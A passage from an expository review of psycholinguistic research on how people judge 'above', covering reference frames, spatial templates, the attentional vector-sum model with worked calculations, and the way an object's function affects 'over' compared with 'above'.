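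For the rock scenes, experts and people early in their careers chose the object-centred answer more than 75% of the time, and both groups chose it significantly less often for the donkeys. Novices chose it about 60% of the time for both kinds of scene. The more experienced groups seem to have learned when geologists use object-centred readings, rather than acquiring a general preference for them.

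Even the lowest figure in the survey, about 35%, is far higher than expected from Carlson's ratings. Kreager and LaDue suggest that forcing people to choose between two flies may have raised it. The hill probably matters too, since a donkey on a slope is tilted much less than one on its side, so the direction out from its back is closer to straight up.

The choice of frame also depends on context in medicine. Weisberg and Chatterjee (2020), in *Reference frames in spatial communication for navigation and sports*, describe a study in which German medical students chose a different frame from law students, but only when the setting was medical. Cialone, Tenbrink and Spiers (2017), in *Sculptors, Architects, and Painters Conceive of Depicted Spaces Differently*, found that painters, unlike the other groups, consistently switched between describing a picture as a flat surface and as a space with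 depth. This could affect how a painter judges "above", because an object can be higher on the page without being higher in the scene, but the study did not test that.

### A person in the picture

A person in the scene adds another possible viewpoint. For example, a photograph might show a man sitting behind a table, facing the camera, with a bottle and a book in front of him. If the bottle is to the left of the book for someone looking at the photograph, it is to the right of the book for the man. The book has no left side of its own, so both descriptions are viewer-centred, with a different viewer in each.

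Barbara Tversky and Bridgette Hard reported in 2009 that about 20% of people describe a scene with a person in it from that person's viewpoint. The proportion is similar for other objects and scenes, whether or not the person is looking at the object. Caption writers who do this will produce captions that most other people consider wrong.

Some people may use a pictured figure's left and right without realizing that there is a choice. Weisberg and Chatterjee showed 58 ultimate frisbee players a stick figure at a road junction, with a house to one side, and asked them to press the left or right arrow key to show which way the figure should go. When the figure faced the players and the instruction was "Go Home", 17 of the 58 mostly pressed the key for the figure's own left or right, even though the house was visibly on the other side of the screen. They had seen examples and completed practice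 trials with feedback. The same people didn't make this mistake when the figure stood on a frisbee field, perhaps because they saw it as an opponent.

### A stable habit or a response to the scene

Some evidence suggests that each person has a fixed frame that a researcher could identify once and use to predict that person's verdicts. Beller and colleagues found that, on average, 92% of a German speaker's answers fitted one pattern, compared with 87% of an American's. Among the Americans, 71% consistently preferred reflection for objects without a front and 23% consistently preferred translation, so most of the disagreement in that group was between people who each had a settled habit. Chinese and especially Tongan speakers were less consistent, at 77% and 61%. But each person answered only twelve similar questions in one sitting, and anyone who settled on a method at the start could have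 kept using it.

Weisberg and Chatterjee tested whether people favor the same frame of reference across different tasks. Frisbee players can describe the same defensive move by a side of the field ("force home") or by a side of the thrower's body ("force forehand"), much as drivers can say "north" or "left". The researchers measured how much faster each player responded to one kind of instruction than to the other, on the field and at the road junction. They had predicted that the two preferences would be correlated, but the correlation was close to zero (0.08). On average, the players were faster with body-based terms on the field and with environment-based terms at the junction. These results are evidence against a general trait, although neither task involved "above" and speed at following an instruction is only an indirect measure of which frame a person would choose.

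Features of the scene have clearer effects. Johannsen and De Ruiter showed the same furniture to some people on a plain white background and to others in a realistic living room. On the white background, people accepted 78% of the object-centred descriptions and 48% of the viewer-centred ones. In the living room, the figures were 55% and 59%. They suggest that people find it easier to imagine standing in a room than among floating furniture. What the objects are used for can also influence which perspective people choose.

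The wording of a request can also affect whether people follow the viewer or the object. Carlson describes a 1990 study by Cox and Isard in which children placed a doll near a toy car that faced away from them. When told to put the doll in front of the car, they tended to put it by the car's own front. When told to place it so that they could pretend to photograph the doll and the car, they put it between themselves and the car. They were split when the instruction mentioned both the photograph and "in front of". Captions describe pictures, so a reader always has some reason to think of the camera's position, which may favour the viewer-centred reading.

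The previous picture may also affect people's judgements. In another part of Johannsen and De Ruiter's experiment, people who had just accepted a description in one frame accepted the next one 89% of the time if it used the same frame and 42% if it used the other, compared with 61% after a neutral picture. Some of this difference could come from stable preferences rather than carry-over, because the analysis included only trials in which the person had accepted the first description. People who always favour the chair's axes would accept two object-centred descriptions in a row without any carry-over. The response times are better evidence of carry-over. When people accepted both descriptions, they took about 0.2 seconds longer over the second if it required a change of frame. The order of captions may therefore influence someone who judges hundreds of them in one sitting.

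## How far the region called "above" extends

Even when everyone uses gravity to define the vertical, "above" has no clear limit. A fly directly over the donkey is certainly above it, and a fly on the grass beside its hooves certainly isn't, but people can disagree about the positions in between. In the 1990s, psychologists began to map these positions. They put a small object at each point on a grid around a reference object and asked people how well a word fitted, or which word they would use.

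### Good, acceptable and bad positions

A map like this is a spatial template. Logan and Sadler proposed in 1996 that each preposition has its own. *Grounding Language in Perception* describes their templates as specifying how appropriate a word such as "above" is at each position in a 7 × 7 grid.

The usual measure of position is the angle between straight up and a line from the reference object to the located object. If the fly is a distance *x* to the side of the donkey and *y* higher, the angle is

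δ = arctan(*x* / *y*)

A fly one metre up and one metre across is therefore at 45°. *A Pragmatic Model of Spatial Language* (Vanooteghem and Schaeken, 2025) describes the standard division of the template into three regions. Positions straight up are good, other positions up to 90° are acceptable, and positions beyond 90° are bad.

The acceptable region includes almost everything higher than the donkey, however far to the side, so it covers nearly all the cases people might disagree about. Logan and Compton added in 1996 that, within that region, ratings keep falling as the angle increases. Vanooteghem and Schaeken object that the theory still doesn't explain why the template has this shape or how a person uses the region to arrive at a rating.

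Hayward and Tarr (1995) measured the decline in *Spatial language and spatial representation*. According to Musca's (2007) summary, all four of their experiments used a 7 × 7 grid with the reference object in the middle and a second object in one of the other 48 positions. In the first experiment, people described each picture with a sentence of the form "The [object] is [relation] the [reference object]". In the second, they rated how well one of four preset words fitted.

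In both tasks, the best region for "above" was a narrow one along the vertical axis, with no definite upper end. Ratings changed fastest close to the axis, so moving a fly slightly to one side lowers its rating more if it starts directly over the donkey than if it is already well off to the side.

In the other two experiments, people had to reproduce a position they had just seen from memory, or say whether it had changed. They did best for positions on the vertical and horizontal axes. In the reproduction task, describing the position in words first made no difference. Hayward and Tarr suggest that spatial words may get their structure from vision.

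A scale from 1 to 7 encourages people to spread their answers out, so the gradual decline in ratings could come from the task. Perhaps "above" applies equally well to the whole upper region, and people rank positions within it only because they are asked to. Hayward and Tarr replied that the free descriptions, which involved no ratings, had shown a similar pattern. But people describing a scene freely also choose between competing words, so someone who doesn't use "above" may still think it is correct.

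### The same grid in English, Japanese and Korean

*Spatial language and spatial representation* (Munnich, Landau and Dosher, 2001) makes this distinction easier to see. It takes its main title from Hayward and Tarr's paper and adapts their experiments for speakers of three languages. In the first experiment, ten English speakers and ten Japanese speakers filled in the blank in "The small circle is ___ the large square" or its Japanese equivalent. They described 144 pictures, which showed either a circle or a small square at each of 72 positions. The large square was three grid cells wide, so a small object could be directly over it without being over its middle.

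The researchers counted how often people used a vertical word such as "above", "over" or "top" with no horizontal word beside it. The averages for positions higher than the large square are:

| Position of the small object | English | Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over the middle of the large square | 98% | 100% |
| Over the large square, but off-centre | 33% | 22% |
| Beyond its left or right edge | 2% | 10% |

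The two languages did not differ reliably on this measure. In both, people used a plain vertical word far less often as soon as the small object left the centre line, even when it was still over the large square.

However, Munnich and colleagues also counted combinations such as "above and to the left". With these included, people used a vertical word almost everywhere except level with the large square or close to it. The region where people say "above" and nothing else is therefore a thin strip, while the region where they use "above" at all covers most of the upper half of the grid. A small object high up and to the left is in the second region but not the first, so two judges could reasonably disagree about a caption that only says "above".

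Vanooteghem and Schaeken propose that competition between descriptions also explains why ratings are especially high on the axis. In their model, the truth of "above" declines smoothly with the angle:

truth = exp(−(δ / β)²)

where β is a number that differs from person to person and is larger for people who are more tolerant of sideways positions. A speaker then favours the description most likely to lead a listener to the right place. For a fly straight up, "above" has no serious competitor. As soon as the fly moves to the left, "above and to the left" becomes a possibility, and "above" loses some of its share. The model assumes that people rate a description according to how likely they would be to use it, so the rating drops as well.

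They tested this with 20 English speakers, who each rated 236 pictures. The evidence that ratings fall as the angle increases was very strong, with a Bayes factor of 687, meaning the data were 687 times as likely if the effect existed as if it didn't. The evidence for a bonus straight up was much weaker, with a Bayes factor of 5.8. A third object in the best position lowered the ratings, and only then was there evidence that distance mattered. This could matter for real pictures, which usually contain other things. A fly that counts as above a lone donkey may fit the caption less well when a bird hovers between them.

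### Where "on" takes over

The region for "above" also has a lower limit. English speakers say that a cup is "on" a table when it rests there and "above" the table when it hovers. Japanese *ue* and Korean *wi* can describe both positions, and speakers can add a verb or adverb to emphasize that the cup is resting or floating.

In their second experiment, Munnich and colleagues showed English and Korean speakers a cup or a basketball at 25 positions on or over a table. When the object touched the table, the English speakers used a contact word such as "on" 97% of the time, compared with 27% for the Korean speakers. Only five of the ten Korean speakers ever used a contact word. A Korean caption can use *wi* for a cup standing on a table, so translating *wi* as "above" could make the caption wrong.

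The difference did not appear in a memory test. Other speakers of the same languages saw two pictures for half a second each and judged whether the object had moved relative to the table. Both groups were right about two thirds of the time when the first picture showed the object touching the table, and about 55% of the time otherwise (guessing would give 50%). Both were best at noticing a move that broke contact. Korean speakers evidently see the gap between cup and table as well as English speakers do, but have less reason to mention it.

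### The attentional vector-sum model

A template records ratings but not how people produce them. Regier and Carlson (2001), in *Grounding Spatial Language in Perception*, proposed a model that calculates the rating from the shape of the reference object and the position of the located object. The model combines two ideas from psychology and neuroscience, that people need visual attention to judge a spatial relation and that the brain seems to represent a direction as a sum of many smaller signals. For example, researchers can predict which way a monkey will move its arm by adding up the directions that individual neurons respond to.

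Kluth, Burigo and Knoeferle, in *Modeling the Directionality of Attention During Spatial Language Comprehension*, set out the formulas. The model treats the located object as a single point. For "above", it first finds the focus of attention, which is the point on top of the reference object directly below the located object. If no point is directly below, it takes the closest one to being so. Every point *i* of the reference object then receives an amount of attention

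*a*ᵢ = exp(−*d*ᵢ / (λσ))

where *d*ᵢ is the distance from that point to the focus, σ is the distance from the focus to the located object, and λ is a number that researchers estimate from people's ratings. Attention is strongest at the focus and fades with distance. Because σ is in the denominator, it fades more slowly when the located object is far away, so a distant fly spreads attention over more of the donkey.

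The model next draws an arrow, or vector, **v**ᵢ from each point of the reference object to the located object. It multiplies each arrow by the attention at its starting point and adds them all up:

direction = Σ *a*ᵢ**v**ᵢ

The angle δ between this combined arrow and straight up determines a provisional rating:

*g*(δ) = slope × δ + intercept

The slope is negative, so larger angles give lower ratings. Finally, the model multiplies by a height term, which is close to 1 for a located object well clear of the reference object's top and close to 0 for one well below it:

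height(*y*) = ½[sig(*y* − hightop, highgain) + sig(*y* − lowtop, 1)]

sig(*x*, gain) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gain × *x*))

above = *g*(δ) × height(*y*)

Here *y* is the height of the located object, and hightop and lowtop are the highest and lowest points along the top of the reference object, which are the same when the top is flat. The function sig is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and highgain controls how steeply one of the two curves rises.

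The model has four parameters. Kluth and colleagues fitted them to Regier and Carlson's data, which came from seven rating experiments covering 337 positions and ten kinds of reference object. With ratings rescaled from 0 to 1, they obtained a slope of −0.005 per degree, an intercept of 0.973, a highgain of 0.083 and a λ of 0.189.

### Two flies and a plank

Suppose a plank is 400 units wide, with negligible thickness. Five points can represent it, at −200, −100, 0, 100 and 200 units from its middle. The near fly is 100 units above the plank's right end. The far fly is 400 units to the right of the middle and 200 units up, so it lies on the same line from the middle as the near fly, but twice as far out.

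A simple rule that measures the angle from the centre of the plank treats the two flies alike. For both,

δ = arctan(2) ≈ 63°

In the attentional model, the focus is the right end of the plank for both flies. The distance σ is 100 for the near fly and about 283 for the far one. Setting λ to 1, for easier arithmetic with so few points, gives these weights:

| Point on the plank | Attention for the near fly | Attention for the far fly |
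| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 (right end) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| 0 (middle) | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| −100 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| −200 (left end) | 0.02 | 0.24 |

The arrows to the near fly go 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400 units to the right, and each goes 100 units up. Multiplying each arrow by its weight and adding the results gives an arrow that goes 86 units right and 157 up, which is 29° from vertical. The same calculation for the far fly gives an arrow that goes 927 units right and 557 up, which is 59° from vertical.

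Both flies are high enough for the height term to be almost exactly 1. With the fitted slope and intercept, their ratings are

near fly: 0.973 − 0.005 × 29 ≈ 0.83

far fly: 0.973 − 0.005 × 59 ≈ 0.68

On Regier and Carlson's scale of 0 to 9, the two flies score about 7.5 and 6.1. The centre-to-centre angle would give both 5.9. Using the fitted λ of 0.189 would keep attention much closer to the focus and widen the gap between their scores.

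### What an angle between centres misses

The near fly rates well because it is directly over part of the plank, and most of the attention in the model falls on that part. Researchers call the direction from the nearest part of the top the proximal orientation, and the direction from the centre of mass the centre-of-mass orientation. Kluth (2019), in *Modeling the Contribution of Visual Attention to Spatial Language Verification*, lists the first three of Regier and Carlson's experiments under these two influences. A rule that uses only the angle between centres leaves out the proximal orientation. This omission matters a good deal for a table or a bridge, but hardly at all for a small, compact reference object, because all its parts lie in nearly the same direction.

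Distance is the second problem. In Regier and Carlson's seventh experiment, ratings depended more on the proximal orientation when the located object was close, and more on the centre-of-mass orientation when it was far away. The model reproduces this effect in the example of the two flies, where the near fly's angle is 34° smaller than the angle from the plank's centre, but the far fly's is only 4° smaller. If the fly kept moving out along the same line, attention would spread more evenly over the plank and the difference would approach zero.

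The angle between centres also doesn't capture how sharply ratings drop when the fly passes below the level of the plank's top. A fly 400 units to the right of the plank's middle and 5 units higher than its top rates about 3.8 out of 9. If the fly is 10 units lower, and so 5 units below the top, the angle changes by less than 2° but the rating falls to 0.9. Nearly all of this drop comes from the height term, which falls from 0.80 to 0.20. Without that term, a fly exactly level with the plank would rate 4.7 out of 9 on the fitted line, because the line's slope is so gentle.

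Later ratings exposed a weakness in the model's choice of centre. In Kluth and Schultheis's *Rating Distributions and Bayesian Inference* (2018), 34 German speakers rated the sentence "Der Punkt ist über dem Objekt" ("The dot is above the object") from 1 to 9. Some of the objects had more of their mass on one side. The researchers placed two dots at equal horizontal distances on either side of the centre of mass and expected equal ratings, but one dot averaged 7.38 and the other 8.18.

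The pattern held for other lopsided objects. People seem to judge from the middle of the object's overall extent rather than its centre of mass. For a donkey with its neck stretched out, this midpoint would be further towards the head than the centre of mass. Versions of the model that used the midpoint fitted the ratings better. The model has no information about what objects are for, which can also shift ratings.

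### Which way attention moves

The arrows in Regier and Carlson's model run from the reference object to the located object. They did not describe this as a movement of attention, but it fits Logan and Sadler's claim that a viewer's attention should move in the same direction, from the donkey to the fly. Kluth, Burigo and Knoeferle (2016) challenged that direction in *Shifts of Attention During Spatial Language Comprehension*, citing Roth and Franconeri's finding that people answer faster when the located object appears first, and a 2015 eye-tracking study by Burigo and Knoeferle.

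In the eye-tracking study, people looked at a display while listening to German sentences with the words for "above" and "below". They often looked from the located object to the reference object, following the order of the sentence. They frequently looked back to the located object only in the task where they had to wait for the sentence to end before judging it. People who never looked back were just as accurate, so the return look may serve to double-check the fit.

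Kluth and colleagues built a version of the model with the arrow reversed. Since the located object is a single point, only one arrow is left, and it needs somewhere to end. The reversed model puts its end on the line between the focus *F*, on top of the reference object, and the centre of mass *C*:

*D* = *C* + (1 − α*d*)(*F* − *C*)

The relative distance *d* is the sideways gap between the objects divided by the reference object's width, plus the vertical gap divided by the reference object's height. When the fly is close, *D* is near the focus. As the fly moves away, *D* moves towards the centre and stops there once α*d* reaches 1. With the fitted α of 0.322, this happens at a relative distance of about 3.1. A fly more than about three box-heights over a box therefore gets its rating from the angle to the box's centre, as in the simple rule.

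On Regier and Carlson's ratings, the original model had a typical error of 7.4% of the scale and the reversed model 7.8%, or about 0.7 points out of 9 for both. The models did equally well when Kluth and colleagues fitted them to a random 70% of the data and tested them on the rest. The reversed model could produce a smaller range of rating patterns, which makes its good fit slightly more impressive.

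None of this shows which way attention moves, as Kluth and colleagues acknowledge. Turning the reversed model's single arrow around and measuring it from straight up instead of straight down leaves every rating the same. Because ratings cannot distinguish the two versions, settling the dispute requires evidence from eye movements and response times. The direction of attention makes little difference when predicting whether people will call a fly "above" a donkey.

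### From a rating to yes or no

Kluth and Schultheis's results suggest that the geometry may not be the main source of variation. In one of the reversed models, the two settings that turn an angle into a rating affected the match with people's answers more than the two that govern the geometry. They caution that this result may be specific to their data and model, but it fits the spread of individual ratings. For the dot that averaged 7.38, people gave every rating from 2 to 9, but not 1. For the dot that averaged 8.18, nobody went below 5.

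To reproduce such a spread, Kluth and Schultheis treat the model's output as the middle of a bell curve and divide the curve with a series of thresholds. The chance of a particular rating *k* is the area between two neighbouring thresholds:

P(*k*) = Φ((*t*ₖ − μ) / *s*) − Φ((*t*ₖ₋₁ − μ) / *s*)

Here μ is the model's output, *s* is the width of the bell curve, the *t* values are the thresholds, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For the lowest and highest ratings, the area extends to the end of the curve. In this version, everyone has the same thresholds but different impressions. People could instead have the same impression but differ in how good a fit must be to get an 8. We can't tell which from a single rating, because someone who gives a low score may think the dot is badly placed or may just rate strictly.

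A yes-or-no question has only one threshold, the cut-off between "above" and "not above". Suppose everyone would give the flies around the plank exactly the ratings calculated earlier, but each person has a different cut-off. The following numbers are invented: the cut-offs follow a bell curve centred on 6 out of 9 with a standard deviation of 1.5. As with "tall", the share of people who say yes to a fly with rating *r* is then

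P(yes) = Φ((*r* − 6) / 1.5)

and putting this share in for *p* in 2*p*(1 − *p*) again gives the chance that two people disagree.

| Position of the fly | Rating | Say yes | Chance that two people disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over the middle of the plank | 8.8 | 97% | 6% |
| Near fly, over the right end | 7.5 | 84% | 27% |
| Far fly, beyond the right end | 6.1 | 53% | 50% |
| Far to the side, just higher than the plank | 3.8 | 7% | 13% |
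| Far to the side, just lower than the plank | 0.9 | under 1% | under 1% |

People disagree about the far fly half the time, although by assumption they all see the fit in the same way. Someone with a cut-off of 5 and someone with a cut-off of 7 would rank the five flies identically and give different answers only for the far fly. Asking them for ratings instead of yes-or-no answers would reveal this agreement.

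Real cut-offs may be much lower than 6 when people judge whether a sentence is true. Vanooteghem and Schaeken also asked their participants to answer "true" or "false", and nearly all answered "true" on almost every trial. The experiment tested each single-direction word at 21 positions, evidently the half of the grid on the correct side of the reference object. For "above", the most extreme position would be three cells to the side and one cell up, or 72° from vertical. The same group's ratings fell clearly as the angle increased, although some individuals' ratings did not.

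The procedure may have exaggerated the agreement. Anyone who gave the same answer on more than 95% of at least 20 consecutive trials saw a prompt asking whether they meant to answer all similar trials that way. If they said yes, the experiment skipped those trials, so a tired participant had an incentive to agree. In earlier true-or-false experiments, which Vanooteghem and Schaeken review, people did answer "true" less often and more slowly at larger angles.

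## How the objects' function and the choice of word change the reading

Most of the pictures behind these templates and models show dots, circles and plain shapes, which don't interact the way objects like umbrellas and saucepans do. When a man holds an umbrella straight over his head but the rain soaks him anyway, people rate "the umbrella is over the man" lower than when the umbrella keeps him dry, even though its position is nearly ideal for "over". Whether he stays dry matters much less to them when the word is "above".

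### What a container does

The effect of function is easiest to see with "at" and "in". Coventry, Prat-Sala and Richards (2001) point out in *The Interplay between Geometry and Function in the Comprehension of Over, Under* that "the man is at the piano" implies that he is playing it. Geometry alone doesn't explain "in" either, as the pear under the upturned bowl showed.

Coventry and the psychologists Garrod and Sanford therefore defined "in" by what the reference object does:

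in(X, Y) is appropriate if people think of Y as doing its job of containing X

In Coventry's earlier experiments, people rated how well "in" described an object sitting on top of a heap, higher than the container's rim. They gave higher ratings when the object moved together with the container and lower ratings when it moved independently. Tilting the container also made people less willing to say "in" if the object looked likely to fall out.

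A container's usual function also affects whether people use "in". In a 1994 study, Coventry, Carmichael and Garrod placed a solid object on top of a pile in either a bowl or a jug. People used "in" more for the bowl. Adding water made them use it less for the jug but made no difference for the bowl, presumably because the water reminded them that jugs are for liquids. *In and on* (Garrod, Ferrier and Campbell, 1999) describes the underlying relation as location control, meaning roughly that one object determines where the other can be. Separate judgements of location control predicted which description people chose, though only under some conditions.

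Nouns can change the reading as well. In a chapter of Evans and Chilton's *Language, Cognition and Space* (2010), Michele Feist describes an experiment in which English speakers used "in" or "on" to describe a coin or a firefly on various supports. They said "in" more often when the support was labelled "bowl" than when it was labelled "plate", "rock" or "slab", and more often for the coin than for the firefly, which can move by itself.

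### Umbrellas in the rain

Coventry and colleagues tested whether function also affects "over", "under", "above" and "below". In their first experiment, 38 students saw 144 pictures, each with a pair of sentences such as "The umbrella is over the man" and "The umbrella is above the man". They rated how appropriate each sentence was, from 1 to 7.

Half the pictures showed someone using an umbrella, a visor, a hard hat or a shield as protection. The object was in its usual position above the person or at an angle of 45° or 90°. In one version the object blocked the rain or whatever else was falling, in another the person was hit anyway, and in a third nothing was falling.

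Across all four prepositions, the average rating was 4.16 for the usual position, 3.77 at 45° and 2.27 at 90°. It was 3.81 when the protection worked, 3.53 when nothing was falling and 2.87 when the protection failed. Both geometry and function affected the ratings, but there were large differences between the words that these averages don't show.

The other pictures showed one object pouring into another, such as a can of beans into a pan or a tap into a bucket. In these, the receiving object tilted instead. The beans landed in the pan, missed it or were absent.

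The table shows how much the ratings for "over" and "above" fell when the function failed and when the object was at 90°, calculated from the average ratings in the paper. The last row is from the second experiment.

| Pictures | "over", function fails | "above", function fails | "over", tilted to 90° | "above", tilted to 90° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protecting | 1.53 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 3.63 |
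| Pouring | 2.17 | 0.64 | 1.25 | 2.76 |
| Protecting, second experiment | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 2.48 |

The objects' function affects people's judgments of "over" more than "above", while geometry affects "above" more. "Under" and "below" differ in the same way. Tilt affects judgments of "over" most in the pouring pictures, perhaps because turning a pan on its side also makes it worse at catching beans.

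In the second experiment, 40 sixth-form students rated the protecting pictures and new versions that replaced the umbrella with a suitcase, the visor with a book, the hard hat with a bucket and the shield with a stool. The replacements had the same dimensions as the originals. Students rated the pictures with replacements somewhat lower overall, but whether the object gave protection mattered just as much. When it didn't, ratings for "over" fell by 1.07 points for the originals and 1.12 for the replacements.

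### When the man lies down

The third experiment added a conflict between frames of reference. The protecting object stayed in the same place, but the man was upright, lying down or upside down. In the last two cases, the umbrella was above him relative to gravity but not relative to his own body. Thirty-six students took part, but one didn't finish and was left out of the analysis.

Ratings for "above" fell from 6.53 with the man upright to 6.36 with him lying down and 6.16 with him upside down. Whether the protection worked had no reliable effect on "above" or "below" this time, but ratings for "over" were 5.87 when it worked and 4.75 when it failed. Ratings for "over" were lowest when the man was lying down, averaging 5.13, compared with 5.64 when he was upright and 5.50 when he was upside down.

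Coventry and colleagues conclude that conflicting frames affect "above" and "below" but not "over" and "under". They attribute the low score for the man lying down to function, because the umbrella is too small to cover his whole body. This is unlikely to be the full explanation. The score for "over" fell by 0.65 points in these pictures when the umbrella was working, but it also fell by 0.46 when there was no rain and by 0.44 when the umbrella let the rain through and so offered little protection to begin with.

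If their conclusion is right, the caption "the fly is over the donkey" should cause less trouble than "the fly is above the donkey" when the donkey is on its side. But the experiment only used positions that were correct relative to gravity, so we don't know whether people would accept "over" for a fly beyond the donkey's back.

The actual scores are less trustworthy than the differences within each experiment. "Over" scored 2.97 in the first experiment and 5.88 in the third for what seems to be the same kind of picture, an upright man and no rain. The "over" and "above" sentences also appeared on the same page, which may have encouraged people to look for a difference between them.

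*Spatial Language and Reference Frame Assignment* (Burigo and Coventry, 2004) provides a partial check, using objects such as stick figures and hourglasses that did not act on each other. When the same 23 people rated all four words on a scale from 1 to 9, "above" and "below" averaged 6.53, while "over" and "under" averaged 5.19. In a later experiment, separate groups rated the two pairs of words, and the overall difference was no longer reliable. But with only 23 people split between the groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

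### Toothpaste, cabinet doors and mailboxes

Function can affect how people use "above" more strongly when one part of an object is especially important. *"What" Effects on "Where"* (Carlson-Radvansky, Covey and Lattanzi, 1999) reports two experiments in which people's use of "above" and "below" depended on the reference object's centre of mass, but also on what that object was for and how it related to the other object.

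*Attention Unites Form and Function in Spatial Language* (Carlson, Regier and colleagues, 2004) describes a task in which people told to place a tube of toothpaste above a toothbrush tended to put it off-centre, towards the bristles. The shift was smaller with a tube of oil paint, so it wasn't due only to the shape of the brush. A drawing with the tube centred and one with it shifted towards the bristles would probably both pass as "above the toothbrush", since the bristles are part of it. Only the best position changes, which matters more to someone drawing a picture than to someone checking one.

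Carlson and colleagues explain this by attention. In one of their experiments, people were quicker to verify that a plant was above or below a watering can when the plant was in line with the spout. The researchers then changed the attentional vector-sum model to give more weight to important parts of the reference object.

Suppose the plank from the earlier example is a toothbrush with its bristles at the right end, and the tube is 200 units up. With the same five points and λ still at 1, the best place for the tube is over the middle. If the bristles receive twice their usual attention (an invented figure), the best place moves about 50 units to the right, a quarter of the way to the bristles.

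Function also changes the region for "in front of". In another chapter of Evans and Chilton's book, Laura Carlson describes an experiment with two dollhouse cabinets that differed only in which side the door opened. Along several lines leading out from the cabinet, people pointed to the best place for "front" and then to the farthest place where the word still applied. The best place was closer to the cabinet on the side with the door handle, where a person would need to be close to reach in. The farthest place did not differ between the sides, and for "back" neither place did.

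The located object also mattered. When showing the best place for "front", people put a toy dog closer to the cabinet than they put a doll. So two people who agree about which way the cabinet faces could still disagree about how far "in front of" extends, because they are thinking of different objects.

How the objects function together can also affect which frame people choose. Carlson-Radvansky and Radvansky (1996), in *The Influence of Functional Relations on Spatial Term Selection*, found that people preferred object-centred descriptions when the objects were functionally related, and descriptions based on the viewer or the surroundings when they weren't. This held both when people rated descriptions and when they produced their own.

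Coventry and colleagues describe a scene with a mail carrier near a mailbox. When the carrier faced the mailbox with a hand out as if to post a letter, people preferred "in front of" the mailbox. When the carrier's back was turned, they preferred "to the left of". But the carrier's orientation changed along with the function, and orientation can matter by itself. In Burigo and Coventry's third experiment, which used unrelated objects, turning the located object upside down lowered the average rating for "above" from 6.32 to 5.53.

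### In the word's meaning or added to it

Researchers disagree about where these effects come from. Coventry, and Garrod and Sanford, argued that function belongs in the dictionary entry for a preposition. Annette Herskovits argued in 1986 that the entry contains an ideal geometric meaning, which speakers stretch according to practical principles. Under a principle Herskovits calls tolerance, a pear on top of a heap counts as "in" the bowl because some of the other objects in the heap are inside it. Barbara Landau and Edward Munnich took a similar position in 1998. As Coventry and colleagues summarize it, the geometric regions are well defined, and function matters only when an object's position doesn't clearly satisfy the geometry.

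The tolerance principle doesn't explain why the rating changed in the movement experiments, because the pear belongs to the same heap whether it moves with the bowl or independently. Herskovits could add another principle about movement, but it would have to refer to what the bowl does to the pear, which is the basis of the functional account.

Landau and Munnich's view makes a clearer prediction. When the umbrella or can is in the ideal position, function should have no effect. These are the average ratings for that position:

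| Pictures | Word | Function works | Nothing falling | Function fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protecting, first experiment | over | 3.57 | 2.97 | 2.14 |
| Protecting, first experiment | above | 5.58 | 5.89 | 5.12 |
| Pouring, first experiment | over | 5.02 | 3.52 | 2.16 |
| Pouring, first experiment | above | 6.03 | 5.62 | 5.56 |
| Upright man, third experiment | over | 6.14 | 5.88 | 4.91 |
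| Upright man, third experiment | above | 6.47 | 6.50 | 6.61 |

The prediction fails for "over". When a can is directly over a pan but its beans miss the pan, ratings of "over" drop by nearly three points. For "above", the differences are small and inconsistent, so something close to Landau and Munnich's view could still be right about that word.

Even for "over", these ratings don't prove that function is part of the meaning. People rated how appropriate a sentence was, and a true sentence can be inappropriate because it misleads. Anyone who hears that the umbrella is over the man will probably assume he is dry. But "the umbrella is over the man, and he's soaked" isn't a contradiction, which suggests that dryness is an assumption rather than part of what "over" means. Asking people whether the sentence was true might have produced a much smaller effect.

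Someone who thinks function matters can reply that people should then make the same assumption with "above". They mostly don't, so English speakers must know something about "over" that makes protection relevant. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that protection is a condition for using "over" correctly.

The suitcase also makes a simple dictionary account less plausible. Nothing in the meaning of "suitcase" involves rain, so people must have worked out its function from the picture. Coventry and colleagues accept this and propose that people combine what they know about the words with what they can see, and that "over" depends more on that combination than "above" does.

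Coventry and colleagues link the difference to the number of uses "over" has. The linguist Claudia Brugman proposed dozens of senses, three of them central: one thing is higher than another without touching it, covers it, or moves across it, as in "the plane flies over the bridge". As with "on" and "in", these could be separate stored senses or one very general meaning that context narrows. Coventry and colleagues say their results can't show which is right.

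Some later theorists try to keep parts of both approaches. Zwarts (2017), in *Spatial semantics*, argues that geometry and function are compatible if we properly separate what a word means from what people infer from context. Gärdenfors, in *The Geometry of Preposition Meanings*, gives each preposition a central meaning but argues that many of these meanings mainly concern forces.

### Whether "above" implies a gap

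Suppose someone draws the fly standing on the donkey's back. The fly is as high as it needs to be, but many English speakers would probably hesitate to call it "above the donkey", because the word suggests a gap. One explanation is that the gap is part of the meaning:

above(A, B) ⇔ higher(A, B) and not touching(A, B)

The other explanation is that "above" only means "higher", and that listeners infer a gap between the objects because the speaker didn't say "on". The philosopher Paul Grice called inferences like this implicatures. A familiar example is "I ate some of the biscuits", which suggests that some are left, although it would still be true if the speaker had eaten them all.

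English speakers have good reason to make the inference, since those in Munnich and colleagues' experiment used a contact word such as "on" for 97% of the objects that touched the table. Suppose a listener initially thinks that a cup is equally likely to be touching the table or hovering over it, and that speakers never use a contact word for a hovering cup. If the speaker doesn't use one, the chance that the cup is touching is

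0.03 / (0.03 + 1) ≈ 3%

The listener can be about 97% sure there is a gap even if the meaning of "above" doesn't include one. Both explanations therefore predict a strong impression that the fly isn't touching the donkey.

Ordinary usage provides some evidence for the inference. One layer of rock can be above another, and a bedroom above a kitchen, with no gap between them. In these cases the speaker is interested in vertical order, so "on" isn't the obvious alternative. Coventry and colleagues' pictures included a man holding an umbrella, and people gave "above" high ratings even though he was touching the handle. That is weaker evidence, because the canopy presumably didn't touch his head.

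Negative sentences seem to support the other explanation. "There is nothing above the table" sounds acceptable when cups are standing on it, but the sentence should be false if "above" just means "higher". Perhaps people take it to be about the empty space over the cups. Other speakers may not share these judgements about examples.

Comparing languages doesn't settle the question either. Japanese *ue* and Korean *wi* can describe both a cup resting on a surface and one hovering over it. They may have a broader meaning than "above", or they may suggest a gap less strongly because speakers don't routinely choose a contact word instead.

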